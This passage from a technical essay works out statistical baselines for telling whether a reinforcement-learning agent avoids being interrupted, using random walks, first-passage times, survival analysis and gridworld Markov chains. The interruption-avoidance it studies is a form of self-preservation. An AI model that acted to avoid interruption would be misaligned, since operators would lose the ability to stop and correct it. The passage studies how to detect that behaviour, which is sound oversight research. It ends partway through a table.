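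The infinite average also depends on the walker having no drift. If the walker drifts to the right by 0.1 units per time unit, on top of its random movement, Randon-Furling and Redner's formulas for a drifting walker give an average of 9.1 time units on the left of the open track and 0.94 on the right.

On the cart's own track, the ratio is finite with or without drift, but it is still sensitive to drift. A drift of 0.25 to the left raises the ratio from 2.4 to 3.1, and the same drift to the right lowers it to 1.8. This drift is small, since random movement alone typically takes the walker a whole unit from its start in the same time. So a slight bias to one side in a learner's policy, which Möhn found even without interruptions, can change the ratio about as much as one might expect from mild avoidance.

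A right edge that doesn't end the run can also produce a surplus of time on the left. *Extremal statistics for a one-dimensional Brownian motion with a reflective boundary* is a useful reference for this case.

This 2023 paper considers a particle that starts one unit from a reflecting wall, with open space on the other side, and calculates the average share of time it spends farther from the wall than where it started. The share starts at one half and rises once the particle has had time to reach the wall. With the wall at +1 and the left side open, the particle spends an average of 51% of its time to the left of its starting point in a run of one time unit, 58% in a run of 4 and 86% in a run of 100. The particle is never interrupted and spends more time on the left only because it has more room there.

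### Time limits and the speed of the walker

Cart Pole's limit of 500 steps also changes the baseline. Near the start of its run, a walker hasn't reached either edge, so it is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The ratio is therefore close to 1 if all runs are short, and it rises towards the values in the table above as the limit increases.

To calculate the ratio with a time limit, we add up p(x, t) only up to that limit, so we need the full time-dependent density. Redner gives it as a sum of waves that fade at different rates. With an absorbing boundary at each end of the cart's track, the slowest wave shrinks by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, every 2.3 time units. This is roughly how long the shape of the track takes to affect the density.

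| Time limit | Ratio if the left edge ends the run | Ratio if it turns the walker back | Ratio with no left edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 4.80 | 15 |
| None | 2.40 | 4.80 | infinite |

In runs of up to one time unit, the left edge makes almost no difference because few walkers have time to reach it. Walkers in these runs spend more time on the left almost entirely because some reach +1 and stop accumulating time. The type of left edge starts to matter at a time limit of around 4 units, and by 100 units it matters more than anything else.

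We need to know how fast the walker moves only when there is a limit, because the limit is a number of steps and the table is in time units. Suppose a coin-tossing walker has 500 steps. If each step is 0.02 units long, the variance of its position grows by 0.02² = 0.0004 per step, so 500 steps amount to 0.2 time units and the ratio is about 1.01. If each step is 0.1 units long, 500 steps amount to 5 time units and the ratio is about 2.3. Neither walker responds to the boundary, and both move on the same track under the same limit, so the ratios differ only because of step length.

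An observer using this baseline for a real cart therefore has to estimate the cart's diffusion rate, for example from how quickly the spread of its positions grows early in a run. Learned behaviour can distort that estimate. A cart that has learned to hold still near the centre will have a low rate, and the baseline for a slow walker is close to an even split. Using 2.4 as the expected ratio for such a cart would set the threshold for detecting avoidance far too high.

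### Why a single run says little

Everything so far concerns averages over many runs, and a single run can look very different. This is clearest for a walker with no boundaries and no drift. On average it spends half its time on each side, but an even split is the least likely outcome for a single long walk.

The *arcsine law*, due to the mathematician Paul Lévy, gives the exact distribution. The probability that such a walker spends at most a share *x* of its time on the left is

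P(share ≤ x) = (2/π) · arcsin √x

On a long walk, the walker has a 20.5% chance of spending at most a tenth of its time on the left and, by symmetry, the same chance of spending at most a tenth on the right. So about 41% of long walks spend at least 90% of their time on one side.

LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws* explains the law through a game in which Peter and Paul bet on tosses of a fair coin. Peter is in the lead while the walk is above zero. In a game of 40 tosses, he has a 12.5% chance of leading the whole time and only a 3.1% chance of leading for exactly half of it. The page also reports a simulation of 10,000 such games and compares the times in the lead with the arcsine curve.

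The proof breaks each walk at its first return to zero. Until that return, the walk is entirely on one side, and either side is equally likely. The walk then starts afresh with fewer tosses left, so the same argument applies again. The results are lopsided because these stretches vary greatly in length. Most returns to zero come soon after the previous one, but occasionally the walk goes far from zero and stays on one side for much of the game. In half of all long games, one player leads throughout the second half. Majumdar (2005), in *Brownian Functionals in Physics and Computer Science*, describes a typical Brownian path as stiff, meaning that it tends to stay on one side of the origin.

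Suppose the cart spends 90% of a single long run on the left side of a track without boundaries. Under the null model, an indifferent Brownian walker would spend at least that much of its time on the left in one run out of five. For a p-value of 5%, the cart would have to spend 99.4% of its time on the left.

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so the share of time on the left varies just as much over a million steps as over a thousand. The share of heads in a series of coin tosses does settle towards one half, because the tosses are independent, but each of the walker's positions depends on the one before it.

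Boundaries change this differently depending on whether they turn the walker back or end the run. If both edges of the cart's track turned the walker back, in the long run it would spread its time evenly along the track, with 2.4/3.4, or 71%, on the left. One sufficiently long run would be enough to measure that share. But when an edge ends the run, the walker rarely has time to cover the track evenly. On the cart's track without a time limit, the time on the left has a mean of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 2.05, so the variation between runs is larger than the quantity we want to measure.

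Restarting the walker helps balance the time it spends on each side. *Arcsine laws for Brownian motion with Poissonian resetting* (2025) studies a Brownian walker that returns to its starting point at random moments. In each stretch between restarts, the fraction of time spent on one side independently follows an arcsine distribution. The total time on that side is the sum of the times from all the stretches, so a large surplus on the left in one stretch may be offset by a surplus on the right in another.

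For runs of equal length on an unbounded track, the share of time a random walker spends on the left has a standard deviation of 0.35 in one run and 0.35/√n when averaged over *n* independent runs. With 100 runs this is 0.035, so an average share of 60% on the left would be almost three standard deviations from one half, whereas 60% in a single run would be well within one.

For the cart's track, 100 independent runs of a Brownian walker would give a pooled ratio of about 2.4 with a standard error of 0.3. This is easily enough to rule out an even split, but a ratio of 3 would be only two standard errors above the baseline. A hundred episodes from one learner generally provide less information than 100 independent runs, because any lasting bias in its policy toward one side affects every episode.

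## How likely, how soon and how often a random walker crosses

A random walker on the cart's track spends 71% of its time on the left, but 71% of its runs end at the interruption boundary on the right. Both figures are 2.4/3.4, the left side's share of the track. An observer might suspect avoidance from the time alone, or attraction to the boundary from the endings alone, so crossings need their own baselines.

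### The chance of reaching the boundary

Suppose a track is N steps long, with the interruption boundary at position N and another absorbing boundary at 0. A walker starts at position *k*. Let h(i) be the chance that a walker at position *i* reaches N before 0. After one toss of a fair coin the walker is at i + 1 or i − 1, so

h(i) = ½ h(i + 1) + ½ h(i − 1)

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line from 0 at position 0 to 1 at position N. The chance of interruption from position k is therefore k/N.

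Mathematicians call this the *gambler's ruin* problem, because the position can also stand for the money of a gambler who bets £1 at a time until one player has nothing left. The lecture notes *Gambler's ruin* find the average length of the game in the same way. If d(i) is the expected number of steps still to come, then

d(i) = 1 + ½ d(i + 1) + ½ d(i − 1)

where the 1 counts the toss just made. The solution that equals zero at both ends is k(N − k). With steps of 0.2 units, the cart's track has k = 12 and N = 17, which gives a 71% chance of interruption and an average run of 60 steps.

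Now suppose that the walker steps towards the interruption boundary with probability *p* and away from it with probability *q* = 1 − p. With ρ = q/p, the chance of interruption becomes

h(k) = (1 − ρᵏ) / (1 − ρᴺ)

Take a track of ten steps with the start in the middle, so that N = 10 and k = 5.

| Chance of stepping towards the boundary | Chance of interruption | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|
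| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 steps |
| 0.49 | 0.45 | 24.9 steps |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 23.2 steps |

A worked example from Columbia University mirrors the last row. A share that starts at $10 and has a 55% chance of rising by $1 each day reaches $15 before $5 with probability 0.73.

A modest bias away from the boundary nearly halves the chance of interruption. It hardly changes the length of the run, because the walker reaches the other end sooner. On a track like this, an observer should record where runs end as well as how long they last.

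The effect of a bias also depends on the size of the steps. If the same track is divided into 100 steps and the walker starts at 50, a 0.49 probability of stepping toward the interruption lowers the chance of interruption to 0.12 instead of 0.45. Border (2021) makes the same point about gamblers in *Simple Random Walk*, where the better player's advantage grows when both players' fortunes are larger relative to the bet. We can therefore infer little about an agent's bias per step from its crossing rate unless we also know the length of its steps.

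### How many episodes a test needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page written for engineers who monitor the share of defective products, has a formula that works equally well for the share of interrupted episodes. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of episodes is

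n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here p₀ is the chance of interruption under the null model and p₁ is the chance we want to detect. On the ten-step track, p₀ is 0.5. Detecting the walker with a step probability of 0.45 takes about 34 episodes, in which we would expect 9 interruptions instead of 17. Detecting the one with a step probability of 0.49 takes about 790 episodes. A continuity correction, which accounts for interruption counts being whole numbers, raises these figures to about 38 and 810 episodes.

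With only 100 episodes, the test would miss the weaker lean about five times in six, so a finding of "no significant avoidance" would be nearly uninformative.

These sample sizes also assume that we know p₀ exactly. If we estimate it from a matched control, we need about 68 episodes from each agent for the stronger lean and nearly 1,600 from each for the weaker one. The episodes must be independent, so 790 episodes from a single trained agent aren't enough to judge a training method.

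### How long a crossing takes

Suppose next that the track is open on the left, and that a Brownian walker starts a distance *b* from the interruption boundary. Time is in the same units as before, so the variance of the walker's position grows by 1 per time unit. Once the walker has reached *b*, it is equally likely to be above or below *b* at any later time. The chance that it has reached *b* by time *t* is therefore twice the chance that an unrestricted walker is above *b* at time *t*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the *survival probability*, the chance that no crossing has happened yet:

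S(t) = erf( b / √(2t) )

The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 and is available in any statistics package. The thesis *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) derives the same formula by placing an imaginary second walker on the far side of the boundary and subtracting its probability density from the real walker's. The formula is accurate even for quite coarse walks. For a coin-tosser five steps from the boundary, it gives a survival probability of 38.3% after 100 steps, which matches the exact answer to three figures.

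The rate at which first crossings occur at time *t* is the slope of the survival curve with its sign reversed:

f(t) = b / √(2πt³) · exp(−b²/2t)

This density peaks early, at b²/3, and then falls off slowly, in proportion to t^(−3/2). The median is about 2.2b², but a tenth of walkers take longer than 63b², and one in a hundred takes longer than 6,300b². As the previous section noted, these rare long runs make the average crossing time infinite, even though every walker eventually crosses. Similarly, in gambler's ruin, the average length of a run is m(N − m), which grows without limit if the boundary stays *m* steps from the start while the other end of the track recedes.

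Because the mean crossing time is infinite, collecting more runs makes the average larger without making it more precise. To see why, *n* runs can be laid end to end, so that the walker first reaches *b*, then 2*b*, and so on up to *nb*. Covering *n* times the distance typically takes *n*² times as long, so dividing by *n* gives an average time per run that is *n* times larger than a typical single run. The average of 100 crossing times has a median of about 220*b*², and the average of 10,000 has a median of about 22,000*b*². If one of two indifferent agents has a much longer average time to interruption, this may only mean that one of its runs wandered unusually far.

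Drift changes these results. If a coin-tosser on an open track starts five steps from the boundary and steps towards it with probability 0.51, it crosses after 250 steps on average. If that probability is 0.49, it has an 18% chance of never crossing.

### Runs that end before a crossing

If an episode reaches its time limit without a crossing, its crossing time is *right-censored*, meaning we know only that it is longer than the limit. It is tempting to drop these runs or to pretend that they crossed at the limit. For a Brownian walker with b = 1 on the open track, these two methods give the following results.

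| Time limit | Runs without a crossing | Average time if we drop them | Average time if we count them as crossing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 8% | 7.6 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 79 | 159 |

The walker and its median crossing time of 2.2 are the same in every row. The averages mostly reflect the experimenter's choice of limit.

The usual remedy is to estimate the whole survival curve. The Kaplan–Meier method does this and includes each censored run for as long as it lasted. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains the method for medical researchers. At every crossing, we multiply the curve's current value by the share of runs still in progress that did not cross. Suppose an operator interrupts three of five episodes, at steps 40, 90 and 200. A power cut ends another at step 60, and the last reaches the limit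 at step 500.

1. At step 40, four of the five runs continue, so the curve falls to 0.80.
2. At step 60, the power cut removes one run. The curve doesn't move, but only three runs are left.
3. At step 90, two of the three continue, and the curve falls to 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53.
4. At step 200, one of the two continues, and the curve falls to 0.27, where it stays until the limit.

The median crossing time is 200 steps, where the curve first drops below one half. There is no median if the run ends before the curve drops that far. For example, with b = 1 and a time limit of 1, about 68% of Brownian walkers have not crossed when the run ends. We can still compare the curves up to the time limit.

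The method assumes that censoring is uninformative, meaning that the runs that drop out were as likely to cross later as the runs that remain. A fixed time limit or a power cut satisfies this assumption, but the left end of the cart's track does not, because a cart that has just reached −2.4 is about as far from +1 as it can get. If we treated such runs as censored, the estimated curve would fall towards zero, as though every cart would eventually cross +1, when only 71% of random walkers do. It is better to keep these runs in the denominator as runs that ended without interruption, and to plot the share of runs interrupted by each time. Whether a falling pole satisfies the assumption is less clear, because a fast-moving cart may be more likely both to drop its pole and to cross.

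To compare two survival curves, researchers commonly use the *log-rank test*. At each crossing, we pool the two groups and ask how many crossings each would expect if group made no difference. If ten runs are still going in each group and one of the twenty crosses, the expected number is 0.5 in each. We then add up the observed and expected numbers, O and E, over the whole period and calculate

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

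which we compare with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In an example from *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, one treatment group had 40 deaths where the test expected 51.95, and the other had 50 where it expected 38.05. This gives χ² = 6.5 and a p-value of about 1%. The ratios of observed to expected deaths, 0.77 and 1.31, also give a rough idea of the size of the effect, a death rate about 0.6 times as high in the first group. For an agent and its matched control, interruptions take the place of deaths.

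A variant of the test compares one group of runs with a theoretical curve instead of a control group. The expected number of interruptions is the sum of −ln S(t) over all runs, where t is the time at which each run ended for whatever reason. A run that lasts 4b² contributes 0.96 expected interruptions under the error-function formula above.

The log-rank test can miss a difference if the curves cross, because an early surplus of interruptions cancels a later deficit. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a comparison of two treatments for multiple myeloma in which one did better in the first year and the other after 32 months. An agent might similarly cross the boundary by accident early in its episodes but be unusually slow to cross later, so it helps to plot the curves as well as test them.

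### How many crossings to expect

If crossing the boundary doesn't end the run, as in a control without interruptions, we can count how often the agent changes sides. A walker that chooses each step by coin toss typically changes sides about 33 times in 10,000 steps, far fewer than the about 5,000 changes we would expect if a fresh coin toss decided its side at every step.

Border gives the exact distribution of the number of times the walker passes from one side of its starting point to the other. If *t* is odd and S_t is the walker's position after *t* steps, then

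P(exactly c sign changes before step t) = 2 · P(S_t = 2c + 1)

The walker is more likely to be at +1 than at +3, more likely to be at +3 than at +5, and so on. Zero is therefore the most likely number of sign changes, however long the walk. In 10,000 steps, the probability of zero changes is only 1.6%, and the probability of ten or fewer is about 17%.

The median number of crossings grows as about 0.34√n, where n is the number of steps. It is 7 for an episode of 500 steps, 33 for 10,000 and about 340 for a million. The number of crossings per step therefore falls as the walk gets longer, even though the walker moves in the same way throughout. An observer could easily mistake this fall for learned caution in an agent that survives longer.

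An interruption boundary is normally some distance from the start, which lowers the numbers further. If it is 50 steps away, 38% of coin-tossers never reach it in 10,000 steps, and the median number of crossings is about 9. Few crossings are therefore evidence of avoidance only if so few would be improbable under a baseline with the same distance and run length.

### Which baselines depend on the steps

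Real agents don't move in equal steps, so it would help to have baselines that hold for steps of any size. The Danish mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen found one. Take a walk whose steps are independent and come from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The probability that the walker stays on the right of its starting point for all of its first *n* steps is

q(n) = (2n choose n) / 4ⁿ ≈ 1/√(πn)

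The formula doesn't include the step distribution, so the result is the same for uniform, normal and exponential step lengths, and even for Lévy flights, in which occasional steps are so large that the variance is infinite. *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013) stresses that the result is exact for every *n*, not only for long walks.

The case of two steps shows why. The first step must go right, which has probability ½. The second step may then also go right, with probability ½, or it may go left but be shorter than the first, with probability ½ × ½. The total is ½ × ¾ = 3/8, as in the formula. This calculation depends on which of the two steps is longer, but not on how much longer it is.

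The result assumes continuous steps because, if steps can have equal lengths, the walker may land exactly on its starting point, and we have to decide whether that counts as a crossing. After 100 steps, q is 5.6% for continuous steps. For a coin-tosser, it is 8.0% if touching the starting point is allowed and 4.0% if it isn't. *Survival probability of random walks and Lévy flights with stochastic resetting* (2022) derives the correction for symmetric steps that are not continuous.

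If the steps are not symmetric, the step distribution matters again. *First-passage statistics of random walks* (2025) describes how the survival probability falls exponentially under a constant drift towards the boundary and levels off above zero under a constant drift away from it. *Closed-form survival probabilities for biased random walks at arbitrary step number* (2025) gives exact formulas for biased coin-tossers after any number of steps, which are needed when there is a time limit. For example, a walker that starts five steps from the boundary on an open track and steps towards it with probability 0.45 has a 32% chance of crossing within 100 steps and a 37% chance of ever crossing. For a fair walker, these figures are 62% and 100%.

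The condition that matters most for the cart is that the walker starts on the boundary. The cart starts one unit away, so the length of its steps matters a great deal. On an open track, a walker that chooses each direction by coin toss has a 97% chance of getting through 500 steps without reaching +1 if its steps are 0.02 units long, and a 35% chance if they are 0.1 units long. *First-return time in fractional kinetics* (2026) proves that step size stops mattering again if the starting distance is random and has the same distribution as the steps. Such a walker is in effect one step into a walk that began on the boundary. An experimenter could arrange this in a simulation, but the cart doesn't meet the condition because it always starts within 0.05 units of the centre.

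The table assumes independent, symmetric steps with finite variance. The first two rows also need the steps to be continuous.

| Baseline | Does it depend on the steps? |
|---|---|
| Chance of staying on one side of the starting point for n steps | No |
| Number of steps spent on each side of the starting point, without boundaries | No |
| Chance of reaching one end of a track before the other | Hardly, if the steps are short compared with the track |
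| Chance of not reaching a distant boundary within n steps | Yes, through the typical step length |
| Average number of steps in a run on a track with two ends | Yes, halving the steps roughly quadruples it |
| Number of sign changes | Yes, through the shape of the distribution |

The second row comes from the thesis *Extreme value statistics and optimization problems in stochastic processes* (2023). For the last row, Erdos and Hunt's *Changes of Sign of Sums of Random Variables* proves estimates of the average number of sign changes that hold for every continuous symmetric distribution, but the average still depends on the distribution of the steps. In 10,000 steps, it is about 39 for a coin-tosser and about 63 for a walker with normally distributed steps. A Lévy flight may change sides far less often, since a single very large step can carry it too far away to return soon.

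None of these results covers steps that depend on one another, and a rolling cart's steps do. A later section deals with persistent walks.

### First-passage times of a learned walker

*A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues, 2021) studies how learning and diffusion interact. The agents lose a point for every step until they cross a boundary, so they have an incentive to cross quickly. In the "heated" parts of the world, the environment adds T random moves to each move the agent chooses, where T is the region's temperature.

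The simplest world is a line of 41 cells with the agent in the middle and an absorbing boundary at each end. Without heat, an agent that heads straight for either end leaves after 21 moves, while a random walker that steps left or right with equal probability takes 21 × 21 = 441 on average. The researchers then heated the right half of the line and compared Q-learners with the best policy they could find by simulation, rather than with a random walker. The Q-learners took only about 1.5% to 2% longer to cross than that policy.

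The agents' choice of side was much less reliable than their speed. The researchers added a drift near the right end that pushed agents back, which made going left faster. With a temperature of 3 and a 20% chance of an extra push at each step, heading right took 3.7% longer, but 94% of the agents still stepped right from the centre. With a 35% chance of a push, heading right took 9.2% longer, and 42% still stepped right. The researchers suggest that random kicks help poorly trained agents reach the boundary early in learning, and that the agents then stick with what worked. Q-learning found the faster side when exploration started out fully random and was gradually reduced.

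In a second world, a 10-by-10 grid, agents could reach the goal by a predictable route of 18 steps or through a heated region. The researchers counted an agent as failed if it took more than 500 steps, and excluded failures from the later analysis. As temperature increased, the share of failures rose at high learning rates and fell at the lowest one. The average crossing times therefore exclude different fractions of agents at different settings, whereas a survival curve would have included them all.

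The experiment on the line shows that crossings can wrongly suggest avoidance. If an operator had been stationed at the left end, 94% of agents would have set off away from the operator, and a test against a fair coin toss would have rejected chance after a handful of independently trained agents. But the agents had nothing to avoid on the left, and would have finished sooner there. A matched control trained on the same heated line would have shown the same bias to the right.

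## Baselines for gridworlds and for interruptions that occur only sometimes

The formulas so far apply to a straight track on which crossing the boundary always ends the run. A gridworld has corners, corridors and several exits, and the operator may stop the agent on only some visits to a tile. We can still calculate a baseline by solving linear equations if the environment has finitely many states and the policy stays fixed.

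### Expected visits and exits

In a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, an agent starts in cell 2 and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves at cell 0 or cell 4. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* uses the same example, with a drunk man wandering between his home and a bar.

Cells 0 and 4 are *absorbing states*, like the two ends of the cart's track. The three inner cells are *transient states*, which the agent may visit several times but eventually leaves for good. The table gives the probability of each move.

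| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 0 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The first three columns, for moves between transient states, form a matrix called Q. The last two, for moves into absorbing states, form R. Multiplying Q by itself *n* times gives the chance that the agent is in each inner cell after *n* steps. Adding up these chances over all *n* gives the expected number of visits:

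N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the visit at the start. The sum equals the inverse because multiplying it by I − Q cancels every term except I. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call N the *fundamental matrix*. Its row for cell 2 is (1, 2, 1), so an agent starting in cell 2 visits cell 1 once, cell 2 twice and cell 3 once on average, and the average run lasts four steps.

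The exit probabilities are the entries of NR. The agent visits cell 1 once on average and steps from there to cell 0 on half of those visits, so it leaves at cell 0 with probability ½. It also leaves at cell 4 with probability ½. If the start varies, we weight the rows of N by the probability of each starting cell. The starting cell can matter a lot in a small environment. For example, an agent that starts in cell 1 leaves at cell 0 with probability ¾.

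If runs have a time limit, we stop adding powers of Q there. Kemeny and Snell also give formulas for the variances. The run length in our corridor has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8. Kemeny and Snell call the means for a similar corridor, where the walker favours one direction, "fairly unreliable estimates" because the variances are so large.

The entries of Q for a real gridworld depend on what happens at the walls. In the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built, an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is, so a random mover in a corner stays put half the time. In *Random walks on complex networks with first-passage resetting* (Huang and Chen, 2021), the walker instead picks one of the open neighbouring cells at random. If no run ever ended, the first walker would spend equal time in every cell of a rectangular room, while the second would spend half as much time in a corner as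 in a cell away from the walls. An observer who used the second walker as the baseline for an agent of the first kind would therefore mistake random movement for an attraction to corners.

### A stop that happens half the time

Now suppose an operator stops the agent on half of its entries into cell 3. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected numbers of visits to the inner cells from which the agent can continue.

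1. The agent steps from cell 2 to cell 1 half the time, so v₁ = ½v₂.
2. It steps from cell 2 to cell 3 half the time and survives half of those entries, so v₃ = ¼v₂.
3. It starts in cell 2 and returns from each neighbour half the time, so v₂ = 1 + ½v₁ + ½v₃.

Putting the first two equations into the third gives v₂ = 1 + ⅜v₂. So v₂ = 1.6, v₁ = 0.8 and v₃ = 0.4. The exit probabilities follow:

- interrupted: ¼ × 1.6 = 0.4
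- exit at cell 0: ½ × 0.8 = 0.4
- exit at cell 4: ½ × 0.4 = 0.2

Without interruption, each exit had a probability of 0.5. With interruption, the agent exits on the left twice as often as on the right, although it still chooses each step by a fair coin toss. The probability of exiting on the left falls by 0.1 because some of the agents stopped in cell 3 would otherwise have wandered back and exited at cell 0.

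The agent may also seem to favour cell 1 over cell 3, depending on how the experimenter records a stop. If the record leaves out the step on which the operator stops the agent, cell 1 gets 0.8 visits and cell 3 gets 0.4. If the record includes that step, both cells get 0.8. If the operator instead held the agent in cell 3 until a 100-step limit, as in the off-switch gridworld, cell 3 would have about 40 recorded steps per episode, and the same random mover would look strongly attracted to the cell where it gets stopped.

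In general, if c(j) is the chance of a stop on entering cell *j*, we multiply every entry in column *j* of Q by 1 − c(j) and send the missing probability to a new absorbing state, "interrupted". In the corridor, if the chance of a stop in cell 3 is *c*, a share 2c/(2 + c) of runs is interrupted. For *c* = 1 this is two-thirds, which agrees with the gambler's ruin formula. An interruption that only overrides the agent's action, as in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, removes no probability, so we fill in the row for that cell from their mixture of the two policies.

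Small differences in the interruption rule change the baseline. Suppose the agent in the corridor also has the actions "up" and "down", which only bump it into a wall. If bumping into the wall in cell 3 counts as entering the cell again, the chance of interruption rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the operator instead tosses a coin once per episode, and on heads stops the agent whenever it enters cell 3, the chance falls to one-third. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the off-switch tile as having a 50% chance of freezing the agent "each episode", which could mean one toss per episode or one per entry, so it is safest to check the code.

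On a continuous track, a *killing rate* k(x) takes the place of the chance of a stop. It is the chance per unit of time that the operator stops a walker at position *x*, and it adds a loss term to the diffusion equation:

∂p/∂t = ½ ∂²p/∂x² − k(x)p

The rate has to be per unit of time. If the chance of a stop were fixed per step, a walker with shorter, more frequent steps would face more chances of being stopped in the same region, and a stop would become almost certain. Suppose the cart's track runs from −2.4 to +2.4, and the operator stops the cart at a constant rate whenever it is beyond +1. By our calculation, a Brownian cart spends 1.2 times as long on the left as on the right at a rate of 0.5 per time unit, 1.5 times as long at a rate of 2, and 2.2 times as long at a rate of 50. The ratio approaches the earlier figure of 2.4 as the stop becomes certain.

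### Interruptions that send the agent back to the start

Many experimenters return an interrupted agent to the start and let the run continue. An agent with a fixed policy is then in the same position as at the beginning, so the run is a series of independent attempts (the *renewal argument*).

Suppose the operator in the corridor returns the agent to cell 2 instead of ending the run. Each attempt has a 60% chance of reaching an exit, so a run takes 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts on average. The expected visits to cells 1, 2 and 3 all grow by this factor, to 1.33, 2.67 and 0.67. The average run now lasts 4.7 steps, longer than the 4 steps of a run without interruptions, and the agent still spends twice as long in cell 1 as in cell 3.

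If the exits return the agent to the start as well, the process goes on forever. Huang and Chen prove that the long-run share of time in cell *j* is then

share of time in j = N(r, j) / Σₖ N(r, k)

where *r* is the starting cell. The numerator is the expected number of visits to *j* in one attempt, and the denominator is the average length of an attempt. For the corridor with the half-time stop, the shares are 29%, 57% and 14%, and an attempt ends every 2.8 steps on average. Huang and Chen tested their formulas with simulations of ten million steps. On a 10-by-10 grid with joined opposite edges and a line of ten cells that send the walker back, the formula and the simulation both gave about one return per 50 steps.

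#### Pooling steps or averaging episodes

These long-run shares pool the time steps from all attempts. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any quantity measured at each step, the long-run average equals the expected total per episode divided by the expected length of an episode. As on the cart's track, averaging each episode's own share can give a different answer. The gap is

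pooled share − average of shares = Cov(share, length) / average length

so the two methods agree only if an episode's share is uncorrelated with its length.

In the corridor without interruptions, every episode spends exactly half its time in cell 2, so pooling all the steps and averaging the episodes' shares both give 50%. When the stop occurs half the time, one episode in four ends on its first move, with cell 2 as its only recorded position. The pooled share for cell 2 is then 57%, but the average of the episodes' shares is 65%.

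Huang's result requires a finite average episode length. Pole-balancing without a time limit fails this condition, because a good enough policy might keep the pole up forever. Even when a long-run average exists, positions recorded only at certain steps can misrepresent it. In the corridor without interruptions, if the agent goes straight back to cell 2 whenever it reaches an exit, it is in cell 2 at every even-numbered step. An experimenter who saved every tenth position would see it only there. Huang fixes this by adding a random delay before some episodes, so that they no longer start at regular intervals.

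#### Boundaries on a continuous track

The renewal argument also applies to Brownian motion. *Freezing transition and shock-like transients in ballistic random walks under threshold resetting* (2026) states that, in general, the walk with an absorbing boundary fully determines the walk with resets at that boundary. So if both ends of the cart's track return the walker to the centre, in the long run it spends 71% of its time on the left, the same as its pooled share when the ends stop it.

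A track with no left edge has no long-run shares. De Bruyne, Randon-Furling and Redner (2020), in *Optimization in First-Passage Resetting*, study a diffusing particle that returns to its start whenever it reaches a threshold. If the threshold is at +1, their formulas give a 66% chance that the particle is on the left after one time unit and a 96% chance after 100. The average number of resets grows only with the square root of time, with about 7.5 in the first 100 time units and about 17 more in the next 900.

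In a learning experiment, this would look like successful avoidance, because the interruption rate falls by about three-quarters and the agent spends more and more of its time on the safe side. But the particle does not learn. It has no drift in either direction, and the time on the left grows because nothing brings it back from a long excursion there. A wall on the left would prevent this, because the process settles into a steady state on a finite interval, as De Bruyne and colleagues show.

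### Interruptions at random times

All of these interruptions depend on where the agent is, but an operator could also interrupt at random times, regardless of position. *Optimization and Growth in First-Passage Resetting* (2020) likewise distinguishes resets at a fixed rate, which are uncorrelated with the particle's position, from resets that the position triggers.

Evans and Majumdar (2011), in *Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting*, worked out the basic case. A particle diffuses on an open line and returns to its starting point x₀ at a constant rate *r*. Long after the beginning, the time since its last return follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/r. The particle has diffused freely since then, so its position has a normal distribution whose variance depends on that time. Averaging over the possible times gives the stationary density

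p(x) = (α/2) · exp(−α|x − x₀|), with α = √(r/D)

where D is the diffusion constant, equal to ½ in the units used here. The density has a sharp peak at the start and falls off equally on both sides, so the particle spends half its time on each.

The density peaks at the start even though, between returns, the particle is as likely to move away from the start as towards it. *Optimal diffusive search* (2012) notes that a potential proportional to |x − x₀|, which exerts a constant pull towards the start, would produce a density of the same form. An observer can tell the two apart by looking at individual moves instead of occupancy.

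Random returns also make the average time to reach a boundary finite. Each attempt has a chance *q* of reaching a boundary at distance *b* before the next return.

1. For diffusion, q = exp(−αb).
2. Returns happen at rate *r*, and an attempt ends in a return with probability 1 − q. The average attempt therefore lasts (1 − q)/r.
3. The particle needs 1/q attempts on average, so the mean first-passage time is

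T = (exp(αb) − 1)/r

Evans and Majumdar found this formula by solving an equation for the survival probability. For a boundary one unit away, T is 5.6 time units if r = 0.1, 3.1 if r = 1.27 (the rate that minimises T), and 8.7 if r = 10. T is longer at the low rate because the particle can wander off for a long time before it is returned, and at the high rate because it rarely has time to reach the boundary between returns. Changing only the rate of random interruptions could therefore make an indifferent agent reach the boundary earlier or later on average, and neither change would be evidence about whether the agent avoids interruption.

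*Random walks on networks with stochastic resetting* (2019) derives the corresponding results for any finite network, such as a gridworld, when the walker returns to a chosen node with a fixed probability at each step.

### Random interruptions as a placebo

An agent that is interrupted in a particular place differs from a matched control without interruptions in two ways. Its interruptions are tied to a place, and they also shorten its episodes and make it restart more often. Interruptions at random times make a useful placebo because they keep the disruption but remove its connection with place.

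In the corridor, the placebo interrupts 40% of runs, the same share as the half-time stop, if it has a 19% chance of stopping the run on each entry into an inner cell.

| Interruption | Visits to cells 1, 2 and 3 | Interrupted | Exit at 0 | Exit at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
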